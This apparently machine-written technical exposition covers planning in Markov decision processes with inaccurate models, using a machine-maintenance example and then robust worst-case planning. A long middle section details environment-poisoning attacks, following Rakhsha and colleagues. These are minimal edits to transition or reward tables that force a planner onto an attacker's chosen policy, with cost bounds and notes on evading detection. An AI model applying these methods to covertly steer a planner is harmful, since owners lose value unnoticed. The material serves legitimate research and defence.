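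If the owner can measure wear, splitting the working state into "fresh" and "worn" solves the problem. When wear is hidden, tracking the time since the last repair partly solves it. A machine is always fresh on its first step after a repair, so running it hard on that step and gently afterward gives a gain of 7.417, more than either fixed policy.

Some merging of states is unavoidable when the state is a continuous quantity such as temperature. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* studies planners that divide the range of states into cells and estimate one transition row per cell and action. It measures the loss in real cost from the worst starting state.

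Under suitable conditions, this loss is at most proportional to the largest Wasserstein-1 distance between a true row and its approximation, for both discounted and average cost. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It suits continuous states because predicting 20.1 degrees instead of 20 counts as a small error, whereas the l1 distance would treat the two predictions as completely different.

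Smaller cells merge fewer unlike states, but each cell has fewer observations. With a fixed set of cells, more data reduce the sampling error but not the error from merging. The results also require costs and transitions to vary gradually with the state. Merging is therefore safe for nearby temperatures that behave alike, but not for fresh and worn machines, because under hard running a fresh machine fails with probability 0 and a worn one with probability 0.5.

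Drift causes another lasting error. Suppose the failure probability of hard running on the first machine has risen steadily from 0.1 to 0.2 over the last 10,000 trials. The average over the whole record is 0.15, so the planner chooses hard running, although gentle running is now better. Using only recent trials reduces this error but increases the sampling error. The best compromise is to use about the last 1,500 trials, which leaves a typical error of 0.013. An error of 0.0125 is enough to change the planner's choice, so that choice is unreliable even with the best number of trials.

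A validation sample does not reveal such errors if it comes from the same record and uses the same states. A second log by the experienced operator would again contain no failures under hard running and would confirm the predicted gain of 10. Mannor and colleagues give a similar warning about models that assume a particular formula for the probabilities, because a wrong formula produces the same error in both samples. In their catalog experiment, they drew individual observations instead of whole customer histories so that the data would fit a Markov process. The 6.3 percent overestimate is therefore due to sampling alone, and a company using the 64-state model could have further errors from whatever those states leave out. To find them, it would have to try the policy on real customers and compare the profit with the forecast.

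## Altering the model so that the planner chooses a given policy

An attacker can look for the smallest change to a transition table that makes the planner choose a particular policy, called the target policy. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) formulates this search as an optimization problem for planners that maximize average reward. Later that year, Rakhsha and colleagues extended it to planners that maximize discounted reward and to attacks that alter rewards and transitions together.

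The planner receives an altered transition table P-hat, altered rewards, or both, and solves the altered process exactly. The attacker knows the true P and r. Let π† be the target policy, and let g† and h† be its gain and bias in the true process. The attacker wants the cheapest change for which

g(π†, P-hat) ≥ g(π, P-hat) + ε for every other deterministic policy π.

Here ε is the margin the attacker wants, rather than the row error it denoted in earlier sections. If the margin is positive, the target policy is the only optimal one, so the attacker does not need to know which algorithm the planner uses or how it breaks ties. A planner that stops value iteration early still returns the target policy if its stopping rule guarantees a shortfall below ε.

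The attacker tries to keep the change to the model small, on the assumption that small changes are harder to notice. To measure a change to the transitions, the attacker takes the l1 distance between the old and new versions of each row and combines these distances with a p-norm, which gives their sum for p = 1 and the largest of them for p = ∞. Rakhsha and colleagues consider p = ∞ the most suitable choice for attacks on a planner.

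In the machine example, the best policy is gentle running, and an attacker might want the planner to choose hard running. Several changes to the maintenance file bring the two policies level, and any slightly larger change makes hard running the planner's choice:

| Altered entries | Largest row error | Sum of row errors | Predicted gain of hard running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle running fails: 0.05 to 0.06 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 7.143 |
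| Hard running fails: 0.20 to 0.1875 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 7.273 |
| Repair succeeds: 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 7.333 |
| All three, by 0.005 each | 0.010 | 0.030 | 7.214 |

Which attack changes the model least depends on how the change is measured. Spreading the change over all three rows minimizes the largest row error, while altering only the gentle row minimizes the sum of the row errors.

The owner also can't detect the first attack from the accounts. The planner predicts a gain of 7.143 for hard running, and the real machine earns exactly that, because the false entry concerns gentle running, which the operator no longer tries. After the other three attacks, the machine earns less than the planner predicted.

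### Why one-state changes are enough

The attack problem has one constraint for every policy other than the target, or A^S − 1 for S states and A actions. With 100 states and two actions, that is about 10^30 constraints. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker needs to check only the target policy's neighbors, which are the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. There are S(A − 1) of these, or 100 in this example.

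The proof uses a formula for the difference in gain between two policies in the same process. Let h be the bias of π, let μ' be the stationary distribution of π', and write Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P-hat(s' | s, a) h(s') for the bracket that value iteration compares. Then

g(π) − g(π') = Σ μ'(s) [Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, π'(s))].

If π' is a neighbor of π, the two policies differ in only one state, so only one term of the sum is nonzero. The difference in gain is then the gap between two brackets, multiplied by the share of time spent in that state under π'.

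Suppose the target policy beats each neighbor by at least ε. Then the target action has the largest bracket in every state, so the target policy is the only optimal one. It remains to show that the same margin holds against policies that differ from it in several states.

For such a policy π', we apply the formula with the bias of π' and the stationary distribution of the target policy. The target policy has the higher gain, so at least one term must be positive. In that state, replacing the action of π' with the target action raises the gain and gives a policy that differs from the target in one fewer state. Repeating this step raises the gain each time and eventually produces a neighbor of the target policy. The gain of π' is therefore no higher than that neighbor's, which is at least ε below the target's.

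This argument requires the process to be ergodic, meaning here that every policy keeps returning to every state. Otherwise, a positive margin may be impossible. For example, in the machine with the extra state "new", two policies that differ only on the first day have the same gain. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) allows non-ergodic processes. It requires the victim to follow the target policy only in the states that this policy visits, and proves new versions of the one-state result.

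### Altering rewards

If the attacker alters only the rewards, every policy keeps its stationary distribution. Each gain is then a fixed weighted average of the rewards, so the constraints are linear. The objective is a norm, which is convex, so standard software can solve the problem quickly.

A solution always exists, because the attacker can lower the reward of every non-target action until that action is unattractive. For action a in state s, the necessary reduction is

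χ_ε(s, a) = max{ 0, [g(neighbor) − g† + ε] / μ(s) },

where "neighbor" is the policy that switches to a in state s and μ(s) is the share of time it spends there. Division by μ(s) is necessary because the neighbor collects the altered reward only during that share of the time. With ε = 0, this is the improvement that policy iteration would find if it started from the target policy.

For the machine, that improvement is 0.143, so the attacker has to lower the recorded reward of gentle running from 8 to just under 7.857. A margin of 0.1 requires a reduction of 0.253.

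Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the cheapest reward attack satisfies

(α/2) max χ_ε ≤ cost ≤ ‖χ_ε‖_p,

where the maximum is over all states and actions, and ‖·‖_p is the p-norm. The upper bound is the cost of the attack just described. In the lower bound, α measures how much the transition rows have in common. It is the smallest overlap between any two rows, where the overlap of two rows is the sum over next states of the smaller of their two probabilities. For the machine, the gentle and repair rows overlap least, and α is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. If two rows have no next state in common, α is zero and the lower bound gives no information.

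When the size of an attack is measured by its largest single change, the attacker can always halve the upper bound, because adding the same constant to every reward raises all gains equally without changing the planner's choice. In the machine example, the attacker can raise the rewards of hard running and repair by 0.0715 and lower that of gentle running by the same amount. The smallest successful attack has size just over 0.0714, between the theorem's bounds of 0.039 and 0.143.

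### Altering transitions

The problem is harder when the attacker alters transitions, because the stationary distributions change as well. The constraints then contain products of unknown transition probabilities and unknown shares of time spent in each state, which generally makes the problem non-convex. A search can therefore stop at an attack that no small adjustment improves, even though a better one exists.

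The attack may also have no solution. Every gain is an average of rewards, so if all rewards lie within ε of each other, no transition table can make the gains of two policies differ by more than ε. The choice of target policy may also make the attack impossible. Suppose the operator could leave a working machine idle for a reward of 0. "Always idle" would then have a gain of 0 under every transition table, and no policy could have a lower gain because no reward is negative. An attacker who can edit rewards can avoid this problem by recording a negative reward for both ways of running the machine.

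Rakhsha and colleagues add the condition P-hat(s' | s, a) ≥ δ P(s' | s, a), where δ is a number between 0 and 1. The attacker may reduce a transition's probability to as little as δ times its true value but may not delete the transition, so the altered process remains ergodic. The condition still allows the attacker to add transitions that are impossible in the true process.

A very small δ permits altered models that take a long time to settle. With δ = 0.0001, for example, the attacker could lower the repair probability from 0.5 to 0.00005, so a repair would take 20,000 steps on average. Rakhsha and colleagues warn that the gain of such a model may poorly describe the average reward over a realistic period.

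### Leaving the target policy's own rows alone

The transition problem becomes easy if the attacker alters only the rows of actions that the target policy does not choose. The target policy then keeps its gain g†, its bias h† and its expected travel times T†(s', s), where T†(s', s) is the average number of steps it takes to get from s' to s, with T†(s, s) = 0.

Only the neighbor's share of time in state s remains unknown, and it equals one divided by the neighbor's average return time to s. The neighbor takes action a in s and then behaves exactly like the target policy until it returns. Its average return time is therefore 1 + Σ P-hat(s' | s, a) T†(s', s). Substituting this into the formula for the difference in gain turns the constraint into

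r(s, a) + Σ P-hat(s' | s, a) [h†(s') + ε T†(s', s)] ≤ g† + h†(s) − ε.

This is linear in the altered row and involves no other altered row. The attack therefore splits into S(A − 1) separate convex problems, one for each non-target action in each state. Each problem has S unknown probabilities and S + 1 linear constraints.

The travel times appear because the attacker wants a margin in gain per step. Sending the neighbor policy to a distant state increases the reward lost each time it takes the non-target action, but it also makes the policy take that action less often. The attacker therefore does best by moving probability to the state with the lowest h†(s') + ε T†(s', s), which may not be the state with the lowest bias.

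For the machine, let f be the recorded failure probability of gentle running. The constraint is

8 + 14.286 (1 − f) + 2εf ≤ 21.429 − ε.

With ε = 0, f must be at least 0.06. A margin of 0.1 raises this minimum to 0.068, and a margin of 0.5 raises it to 0.102, about twice the true value. The margin is only 4.476 when f = 1, so a larger margin requires altering the other rows.

The same reasoning gives an exact feasibility test. For each non-target action, the attacker moves as much probability as δ allows to the state with the lowest h†(s') + ε T†(s', s). If the constraint is still violated, no allowed change to that row can satisfy it. If the constraint holds for every non-target action, the attack is possible. An attacker who may also alter the target policy's rows can sometimes succeed even when the attack fails this test.

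Leaving the target actions' rows unchanged usually means that an attack on a planner must alter the model more. In the machine example, the largest row error must then be at least 0.02, instead of 0.01. The restriction is more useful against an agent that learns from live feedback, because the attacker then doesn't have to alter anything when the agent takes the target action.

### What a transition attack costs

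The extended paper gives a lower bound for attacks on rewards and transitions together. If the attacker alters only transitions and the planner maximizes average reward, it becomes

cost ≥ δ α max χ_0 / sp(h†).

The factor max χ_0 is the largest lead that any non-target action has over the target action in the true process, and the attacker has to eliminate this lead. A row error of size c changes an action's bracket by at most c sp(h†)/2, so an attack needs smaller changes to the model when the span is large. A large span makes a planner sensitive to accidental errors for the same reason.

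For the machine with δ = 0.0001, the bound is only 0.00000055, while the smallest successful attack has size 0.01. Most of this gap comes from the factor δ. The overlap between the altered rows is unknown in advance, so the proof uses the smallest value that δ permits, δα. In the smallest successful attack, the overlap is 0.56, and using this value instead of δα would give a bound of 0.0056.

The loss bound for accidental errors gives a more useful limit. If the best policy and the target policy are both unichain in the true process, an attack that costs the owner L per step needs a largest row error of at least

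2L / (sp(h*) + sp(h†)).

For the machine, this is 0.0090, close to the true minimum. To cause a large loss, the attacker needs either a large change or a process with a large span.

Rakhsha and colleagues obtain an upper bound by constructing an attack. It picks the state with the lowest bias under the target policy and redirects part of each competing row to it. Let D† be the longest expected travel time between two states under the target policy, and let

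β(s, a) = g† + h†(s) − r(s, a) − min h† − δ sp(h†).

Apart from the small last term, β is the lead that the target action would have if action a always led to the worst state. The attack succeeds if β(s, a) ≥ ε(1 + D†) for every non-target action that does not already trail by the required margin. It redirects at most a fraction

Λ(s, a) = [χ_0(s, a) + ε(1 + D†)] / [χ_0(s, a) + β(s, a)]

of each competing row and leaves the other rows alone. The numerator is the competing action's current lead plus an allowance for the margin. The denominator is the total reduction available from redirecting the row as far as δ allows. Moving a fraction Λ of a row changes it by at most 2Λ in l1 distance, so the cost is at most 2‖Λ‖_p.

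In the machine, D† is 5 and β is about 13.43. With no margin, the upper bound is 0.0211, and the exact cost of altering only the gentle row is 0.02. With a margin of 0.1, the bound rises to 0.109, while the exact cost is 0.036. The bound is looser here because it allows for a return time of 1 + D† = 6 steps, while the average is 1.14. The condition on β guarantees an attack only for margins up to 2.24, about half the true limit of 4.476.

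### Altering rewards and transitions together

An attacker who can edit both tables has to decide which changes are cheaper. In the extended paper, the cost for each state and action is C_r times the change in reward plus C_p times the row error. The attacker again combines these costs with a p-norm. For average reward, the lower bound is

cost ≥ δ α max χ_0 / (2/C_r + sp(h†)/C_p).

The two terms in the denominator measure how much a unit of cost can achieve by changing rewards and by changing transitions. If C_r is very large, the first term is negligible, and the formula reduces to the bound for changing transitions alone.

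Moving probability from state x to the lowest-bias state requires a smaller weighted change than lowering the reward when C_r [h†(x) − min h†] > 2C_p, where C_r and C_p are the weights on reward and transition changes. With the values from the paper's experiments, C_r = 3 and C_p = 1, the left side is 42.9 for the machine and the right side is 2. Eliminating gentle running's lead takes a weighted change of 0.43 to its reward but only 0.02 to its transition row.

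The paper's upper bound comes from an attack that first moves probability away from the states with the highest bias, then makes up the rest by lowering rewards. Its cost is at most

‖C_p G + C_r (χ_β − F)‖_p.

Here χ_β is the total reduction required for each competing action, including an allowance for the margin. G is the row error from moving probability, and F is the part of the reduction achieved by moving it. The attack moves either as much of a state's probability as δ allows or none. In the machine, moving nearly all the probability of "working" would far exceed the necessary reduction when the margin is small, so the attack changes only rewards. With no margin, the resulting bound is 0.43, more than forty times the size of the smallest successful attack.

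### Experiments on small processes

Rakhsha and colleagues tested their attacks on a chain of four states with two actions, left and right. An action moves the agent in the intended direction with probability 0.9; otherwise the next state is random. Two states give a reward of 0.5, one gives −0.5, and they varied the fourth state's reward from −5 to 5. The target policy was to go right in every state. They also varied the required margin from 0 to 1, set δ to 0.0001, and measured the size of each attack by the largest change it made.

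Reward attacks always succeeded, but larger margins required larger changes to the rewards. Transition attacks became infeasible above a margin of 0.85. Both kinds of attack sometimes needed much smaller changes when they could also alter the target policy's own entries.

The margin is plausibly limited because rewards in the chain do not depend on the action, so the attacker can make "left" worse than "right" only by making it lead to worse states. Suppose that going right from some state leads to the worst state with probability 0.925 (0.9 plus a quarter of 0.1). Even if going left always led there, the two probabilities would differ by only 0.075. To widen the margin further, the attacker would have to alter the target policy's own transition rows.

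However, the figure of 0.85 comes from an approximate search. The search first generates transition tables that raise the target policy's gain by altering that policy's own rows. For each table, it then solves the easy problem for the remaining rows, and it keeps the lowest-cost result. The search can miss attacks, so its failure to find any above 0.85 does not by itself prove that none exist, and the reported costs may be higher than necessary.

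The approximate search took much longer than the convex problems:

| What the attacker may alter | 4 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| All rewards | 0.011 s | 0.83 s |
| Rewards of non-target actions | 0.0003 s | 0.62 s |
| All transitions | 3.30 s | 157 s |
| Transitions of non-target actions | 0.034 s | 1.17 s |
| All rewards and transitions | 8.35 s | 273 s |
| Rewards and transitions of non-target actions | 0.06 s | 1.27 s |

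The last two rows come from separate timings in the extended paper. Its attacks on rewards and transitions together could need much smaller changes than attacks on either alone. The plotted results are for a discount factor of 0.99, at which transition attacks failed above a margin of 0.75. Rakhsha and colleagues describe the average-reward results as very similar.

A second test used a navigation task with nine states and two actions in each. Three states gave a reward of −2.5, two gave 1 and three gave 0, while the reward of the ninth varied as before. Actions again succeeded with probability 0.9. The main findings were the same as for the chain.

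### How easy an attack really is

Rakhsha and colleagues conclude that, under mild conditions, an attacker can easily make the victim adopt any policy. This follows from the theorem if the attacker can freely edit the reward table of an ergodic process. If the attacker can edit only transitions, whether the conclusion holds depends on the target policy and the margin, as the examples of the idle machine and the chain show.

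The assumption that the attacker knows the whole process can be weakened. To steer the planner, the attacker needs only the table that the planner would otherwise solve, and anyone who can edit the maintenance file can also read that table. The attacker needs the true probabilities only to predict the harm. An attacker who must act before the final table exists needs a larger margin to allow for errors, which requires a more visible change. Later work relaxes the assumption for other kinds of attack. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers attackers who know neither the learner nor the environment, and in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024) the attacker changes the rewards and next states that a learning agent observes.

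Assuming ergodicity is a stronger restriction, and it can make a planner look safer than it is. The second machine is not ergodic, because full load eventually destroys it and it never returns from the destroyed state. Deleting the small probability of destruction from the model makes the planner choose full load, whether an attacker deletes it or someone omits it by accident. The theory does not cover this attack because it assumes ergodicity and because δ forbids deleting a transition, but a real attacker is not bound by either condition.

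Whether an attack is possible also depends on the freedom to alter every entry separately and without limit. Mohammadi and colleagues cite earlier work by Rangi and others in which limits on the size of rewards make some reward attacks impossible. Their own attacker can influence the victim only through a second agent's behavior, and deciding whether such an attack is possible is NP-hard. In a one-step example, the victim earns 1 for matching the other agent's choice between two actions, or a fixed reward r for doing nothing. However the other agent randomizes, one of the two actions matches at least half the time, so the attacker can make doing nothing best by a margin ε only if r is at least 0.5 + ε. An attacker who could change the rewards could raise r to 1 + ε instead.

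*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) finds similar limits for agents that learn from altered rewards. It studies processes whose rewards and transitions are linear functions of features. Because actions can share features, lowering the reward of one can also lower the reward of the target action. A convex program determines whether the attacker can force the target policy at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

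They tested this on approximate linear models of three control tasks, with 100 models predicted to be vulnerable and 100 predicted to be robust for each task. The attacks succeeded in 97 to 100 percent of the vulnerable models and failed in 88 to 93 percent of the robust ones. These results concern learning agents and do not directly test attacks on planners, but they show that the choice of target and the structure of the process can protect an undefended victim.

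The small size of the test processes is a weaker objection. Rakhsha and colleagues leave large and continuous environments to future work, and 100 states is few for a practical planning problem. But the attack on non-target rows splits into small separate problems that an attacker can solve in parallel, and the required gain, bias and travel times come from systems of linear equations. If a planner can solve a large table exactly, there is little reason to think that an attacker with the same table could not do these calculations.

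The experiments also include no defender. The planner accepts any table, and the size of the change serves as a proxy for the risk of discovery. For the machine, the smallest attack on the gentle row is hard to detect from a short record. After 100 trials of gentle running, the estimated failure probability has a standard error of 0.022, more than twice the change from 0.05 to 0.06. That change equals two standard errors only after about 1,900 trials. An owner with a longer record could notice even this attack, and an attack with a margin of 0.5 would be much easier to notice. Whether an attack is stealthy thus depends on what the owner can compare the table with, which the norm of the change does not measure.

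## Planning against the worst model in an uncertainty set

A planner that does not trust its transition table can plan for many tables at once. The uncertainty set U is the collection of models it guards against, usually all those within some distance of the nominal model P-hat. The robust planner looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of min over P in U of R(π, P),

where R(π, P) is the discounted reward of policy π under model P. Researchers often describe this as a game against an imaginary opponent called nature. The planner commits to a policy, and nature then picks the model in U that is worst for that policy. If U contains the true model, the real expected reward cannot be lower than this worst case, whatever caused the error in P-hat. Grand-Clément adds a statistical version. If a set built from data contains the true model with probability 95 percent, then the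 robust policy earns at least its computed worst case with at least that probability.

Satia and Lave published the first paper on the problem in 1973. They let nature choose each transition row separately and noted the similarity to the two-player stochastic games that Shapley had introduced in 1953. Givan and co-authors later studied models in which each probability lies in a known interval. In separate 2005 papers, Iyengar and Nilim and El Ghaoui developed the dynamic programming that most later work uses. In 2013, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem studied sets in which nature chooses all of a state's rows together, and called these sets "s-rectangular".

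### Why arbitrary sets are hard

For an arbitrary uncertainty set, even calculating the worst case of a single fixed policy is NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves this with a process that has n states, no choices, and a reward of 1 in the starting state only. The uncertainty set contains every transition table that follows the arrows of a given network and whose rows and columns each add up to 1. The column condition limits the average return time to the starting state to at most n steps. Slower returns lower the total discounted reward, but it can fall to 1/(1 − γ^n) only if every return takes exactly n steps. That requires a route through the network that visits every state once before returning to the start. Deciding whether such a route exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard.

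The condition on the columns makes the problem difficult because choosing one row restricts the choice of the others. The worst model therefore cannot be found by picking the worst row for each state separately.

Finding the best policy can be computationally hard even with only two candidate models. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves this for deterministic policies by encoding the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. For each number, the planner chooses between an action that adds the number to the cost under the first model and one that adds it to the cost under the second. The worst-case cost is the larger of the two sums, so the best deterministic policy finds an equal split whenever one exists. Randomizing makes this example easy, because tossing a fair coin for each number gives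 an expected cost of half the total under both models, but it does not remove the difficulty for arbitrary uncertainty sets.

### Rectangular sets

Rectangularity limits the links between rows. In an sa-rectangular set, nature picks the row for each state and action from a separate set U(s, a), independently of the other rows. In an s-rectangular set, nature picks all the rows of one state together from a set U(s), independently of the other states. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

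With either kind of set, nature's problem of choosing the worst model for a fixed policy is itself a Markov decision process. Nature's actions in a state are the rows it may choose there, and its reward is the negative of the planner's, so dynamic programming can find the worst model. Grand-Clément also proves a converse for closed convex sets. If dynamic programming gives the right worst case for every discount factor, starting distribution and reward table, including rewards that depend on the next state, the set must be s-rectangular.

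### The robust Bellman update

For an sa-rectangular set, the robust Bellman equation is

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s') v(s') ].

It differs from the ordinary equation only in the inner minimum, and robust value iteration applies it sweep by sweep in the same way.

The update is still a contraction. Let v and w be two value vectors that differ by at most d in any state, and let p be the worst row for w. The expected value of v under p is at most d higher than that of w. The worst row for v gives an expected value no higher than p does, so the minimum for v exceeds the minimum for w by at most d. The same holds with v and w swapped. Taking the maximum over actions does not increase the difference, and multiplying by γ reduces it to at most γd. Each sweep therefore multiplies the distance from the solution by at most γ, as in ordinary value iteration.

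Let P* be the model made up of the minimizing rows at the solution, and let π be the policy that takes the maximizing actions. Then π is an optimal policy for P*, and P* is a worst model for π. The worst-case value is therefore the same whether the policy or the model is chosen first. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, let the model change at every step. This does not lower the worst-case value, because the minimizing row depends only on the current state and action.

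The robust policy is thus an ordinary optimal policy for one pessimistic model. The planner cannot determine that model in advance, because the worst-case transition probabilities depend on the values of the next states.

### When a coin toss helps

With an sa-rectangular set, randomizing over actions has no benefit. Each action's worst row is independent of the others, so randomizing only averages the actions' worst-case values, as in an ordinary decision process.

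With an s-rectangular set, there may be no model in which every action is bad. Suppose the mechanic can repair the failed machine by method A or method B, and the owner knows only that their success probabilities add up to 1. If the mechanic always uses the same method, the repair never succeeds in the worst model, which gives that method a success probability of 0. But a mechanic who tosses a fair coin to choose the method for each attempt succeeds with probability p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 0.5, whatever the success probability p of method A. No policy can guarantee more, since the set includes the model in which both methods succeed half the time. If the set were sa-rectangular and each probability could be anything from 0 to 1, both would be 0 in the worst model, and tossing a coin would not help.

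Memory can help too if the set leaves out mixtures. Suppose one method always works and the other never does, so p is either 0 or 1. The mechanic should try one method and, if it fails, use the other from then on. Every later repair takes one step, while the coin-tossing mechanic needs two on average. Grand-Clément uses a similar example to show that the best policy for an s-rectangular set may depend on the past. When the set also contains the values between 0 and 1, p can be 0.5, and then the mechanic has nothing to learn. If an s-rectangular set is closed and contains all its mixtures, some policy without memory is optimal.

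The s-rectangular update takes more computation because the planner has to solve a small game in each state, choosing action probabilities against nature's joint choice of rows. The planner never needs to mix more than dim U(s) + 1 actions. In the repair example, U(s) is a line, so two actions are enough. The best probabilities can be irrational even when all the inputs are simple fractions, as in one of Grand-Clément's examples, where the planner should take an action with probability √3 − 1, about 0.732. In practice, programs therefore compute approximate policies.

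### Finding the worst row in an l1 ball

The cost of a robust sweep depends on how quickly the planner can find the worst row. An l1 ball contains every row p whose l1 distance from the nominal row p-hat is at most ε. For this set, the calculation is short:

1. Sort the next states by their value v(s').
2. Let m be the smaller of ε/2 and 1 − p-hat(lowest), where "lowest" is the state with the lowest value.
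3. Add m to the probability of that state.
4. Remove a total of m from the other states, starting with the highest-valued one and moving down the list whenever a probability reaches zero.
5. Use the new row to calculate the expected value.

The probability moved can total at most half the radius, because the l1 distance counts each shift twice, once where probability leaves and once where it arrives. Moving a unit of probability from one state to another lowers the expected value by the difference between their values, so the largest reduction comes from moving it from the best states to the worst.

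For example, suppose three next states have values 10, 6 and 0 and nominal probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. With ε = 0.4, the algorithm moves 0.2 of probability to the worst state. It takes all 0.1 from the best state and the other 0.1 from the middle one. The new probabilities are 0, 0.6 and 0.4, and the expected value falls from 5.2 to 3.6.

All rows in a sweep use the same values, so the planner needs to sort the states only once per sweep. The reduction in expected value is at most ½ ε sp(v), the same limit as for an accidental error of this size. Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, gave fast methods for l1 balls and several other shapes, and later papers extended some of them to s-rectangular sets.

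### What different sets allow

An uncertainty set also determines which transitions nature can add or delete. Every set in the table except the interval set has p-hat as its reference row.

| Set | Rows it contains | Can nature add a transition with nominal probability zero? | Can nature delete a transition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | Each probability lies between its own limits | Only if its upper limit is positive | Only if its lower limit is zero |
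| l1 ball | Σ \|p − p-hat\| ≤ ε | Yes, to any state in the table | Yes, if its probability is at most ε/2 |
| KL ball | Σ p ln(p / p-hat) ≤ β | No | Yes, if β is large enough |
| Wasserstein ball | Probability times distance moved is at most w | Yes, but less probability to distant states | Yes, if another state is close enough |
| Contamination | p = (1 − R) p-hat + R q, for any row q | Yes, to any state in the table | No, if R is below 1 |

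Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is infinite if p gives positive probability to a state where p-hat gives none, so no model in a KL ball of any size can add a transition that the nominal model rules out. Among the remaining transitions, nature shifts probability toward low-valued states. Some authors swap p and p-hat in the formula, which lets nature add transitions but not delete them.

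A Wasserstein ball uses the distance introduced earlier for continuous states. With a radius of w = 0.02, nature can move a probability of 0.02 to a state at distance 1 but only 0.002 to a state at distance 10. Grand-Clément instead applies Wasserstein balls to a probability distribution over whole sets of rows, and nature draws a new set from this distribution at each step. Only the average rows affect the expected reward, so this problem reduces to an ordinary robust one.

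Wang and Zou use the contamination set, in which the next state comes from an arbitrary distribution with probability R and from the nominal model otherwise. The worst expected value is (1 − R) times the nominal one plus R times the lowest value of any state. A learning program can estimate this worst case from one observed transition at a time, without storing a transition table. The contamination set lies inside the l1 ball of radius 2R, so planning against that ball is at least as cautious. Wang and Zou conclude the opposite from the same fact, calling the l1 ball less conservative.

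The second machine shows how much the zeros matter. Its table omits the 0.001 probability of destruction at full load. With a discount factor of 0.9999, half load is the right choice, but the robust planner finds it with only one of these three sets:

| Set | Worst-case value of full load | Worst-case value of half load | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL ball of any size | 10,000 | 5,000 | Full load |
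| l1 ball of radius 0.002 | 909 | 455 | Full load |
| Interval from 0 to 0.001 for destruction at full load only | 909 | 5,000 | Half load |

The KL ball cannot include the missing failure. The l1 ball includes it but adds the same risk to half load, so the comparison between the two loads does not change. The interval set works because an engineer knew which load was dangerous. None of these sets can add a state that is missing from the table.

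### Worst-case planning for the machine

Suppose the first machine fails with probability 0.15 to 0.25 when run hard and 0.03 to 0.07 when run gently, while the repair probability is exactly 0.5. Each policy's gain falls as its failure probability rises, so the worst case is the top of each interval. The worst-case gain is 5/0.75 = 6.667 for running hard and 4/0.57 = 7.018 for running gently, so the robust planner runs the machine gently. We can compare the gains directly here because there are only two policies, but the general theory of robust average reward needs more care.

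The discounted update also leads to gentle running at γ = 0.99. A failed machine is worth less than a working one, so the worst case is always the highest failure probability. From the working state, the worst-case values are 671 for hard running and 703 for gentle running.

Here, the planner would have chosen gentle running from the midpoints of the intervals anyway. Planning for the worst case makes a difference when the nominal table is misleading. For example, the earlier file lists 0.18 for hard running, which leads an ordinary planner to run the machine hard. A robust planner that allows an error of 0.05 in this entry computes a worst-case gain of 5/0.73 = 6.849 for hard running. This is below the 7.018 from gentle running, so the planner chooses gentle running. If 0.18 were the true probability, however, this choice would lower the owner's gain by 0.080 per step.

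The intervals also make one of the earlier attacks harder. If the robust planner centers its intervals on the recorded values and keeps their widths, an attacker who wants it to choose hard running has to raise the recorded failure probability of gentle running above 0.08 instead of 0.06, which triples the required change. The set offers no further protection, because it moves with the altered table. Since gentle running has the narrower interval, the robust planner favors it from the start, so an attacker who wanted gentle running on a machine that should run hard would have an easier task than before.

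The shape of the set can decide the choice. The next table compares three sets that all allow hard running to fail with probability 0.25:

| Set | Highest failure probability of gentle running | Worst gain, hard | Worst gain, gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intervals above | 0.07 | 6.667 | 7.018 |
| KL ball with β = 0.0074 | 0.079 | 6.667 | 6.913 |
| l1 ball with ε = 0.1 | 0.10 | 6.667 | 6.667 |

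With the l1 ball, the two policies tie at one radius. At any larger radius, the robust planner chooses hard running, although gentle running is better under the nominal model. At ε = 0.12, the worst-case gains are 6.579 for hard running and 6.557 for gentle running.

This happens because pessimism lowers the value of a working machine. As in ordinary value iteration, gentle running is better only if the loss from a breakdown exceeds 13.33. That loss is twice the gain, so gentle running is no longer better once the worst-case gain falls below 6.667. A worst-case robust policy can therefore be riskier than the ordinary one.

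### Sets that link the rows

Rectangular sets are easy to compute with, but they can combine errors that would never occur together. For example, the owner may know that the next batch of spare parts will be either cheap or good. Cheap parts fail more often, with probabilities of 0.25 under hard running and 0.07 under gentle running, but the repair probability stays at its usual 0.5. Good parts fail with the usual probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05, but they are scarce, so the repair probability falls to 0.4. The gain of gentle running is 7.111 with good parts and 7.018 with cheap ones, so 7.018 is its true worst case. The smallest rectangular set that contains both models also contains a model with the frequent failures of cheap parts and the slow repairs of good ones, for which the gain is only 6.809. This is a valid lower limit, but it is too pessimistic because that combination cannot happen.

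Some linked sets are still manageable. Grand-Clément describes sets in which every row is a known mixture of a few uncertain distributions, called factors. If rewards do not depend on the next state, the planner can treat each factor as an intermediate state whose row nature chooses independently. The enlarged problem is sa-rectangular, and a deterministic policy is again enough. If rewards do depend on the next state, calculating one policy's worst case is NP-hard even with a single factor. The averages of such rewards depend on the model nature picks, so they cannot simply replace the rewards as they could in an ordinary decision process.

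"Lightning Does not Strike Twice" allows the transition probabilities to depart from their nominal rows at most k times. The planner adds the number of past departures to the state, which multiplies the number of states by k + 1, and then uses dynamic programming. This assumes that the planner can tell when a departure has occurred, but an operator who sees one breakdown, for example, cannot tell whether its probability was 0.05 or 0.07.

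For more general links, researchers use methods that adjust the policy gradually instead of solving a Bellman equation. According to *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026), some of these methods can find a policy's true worst case, but they require a lot of computation.

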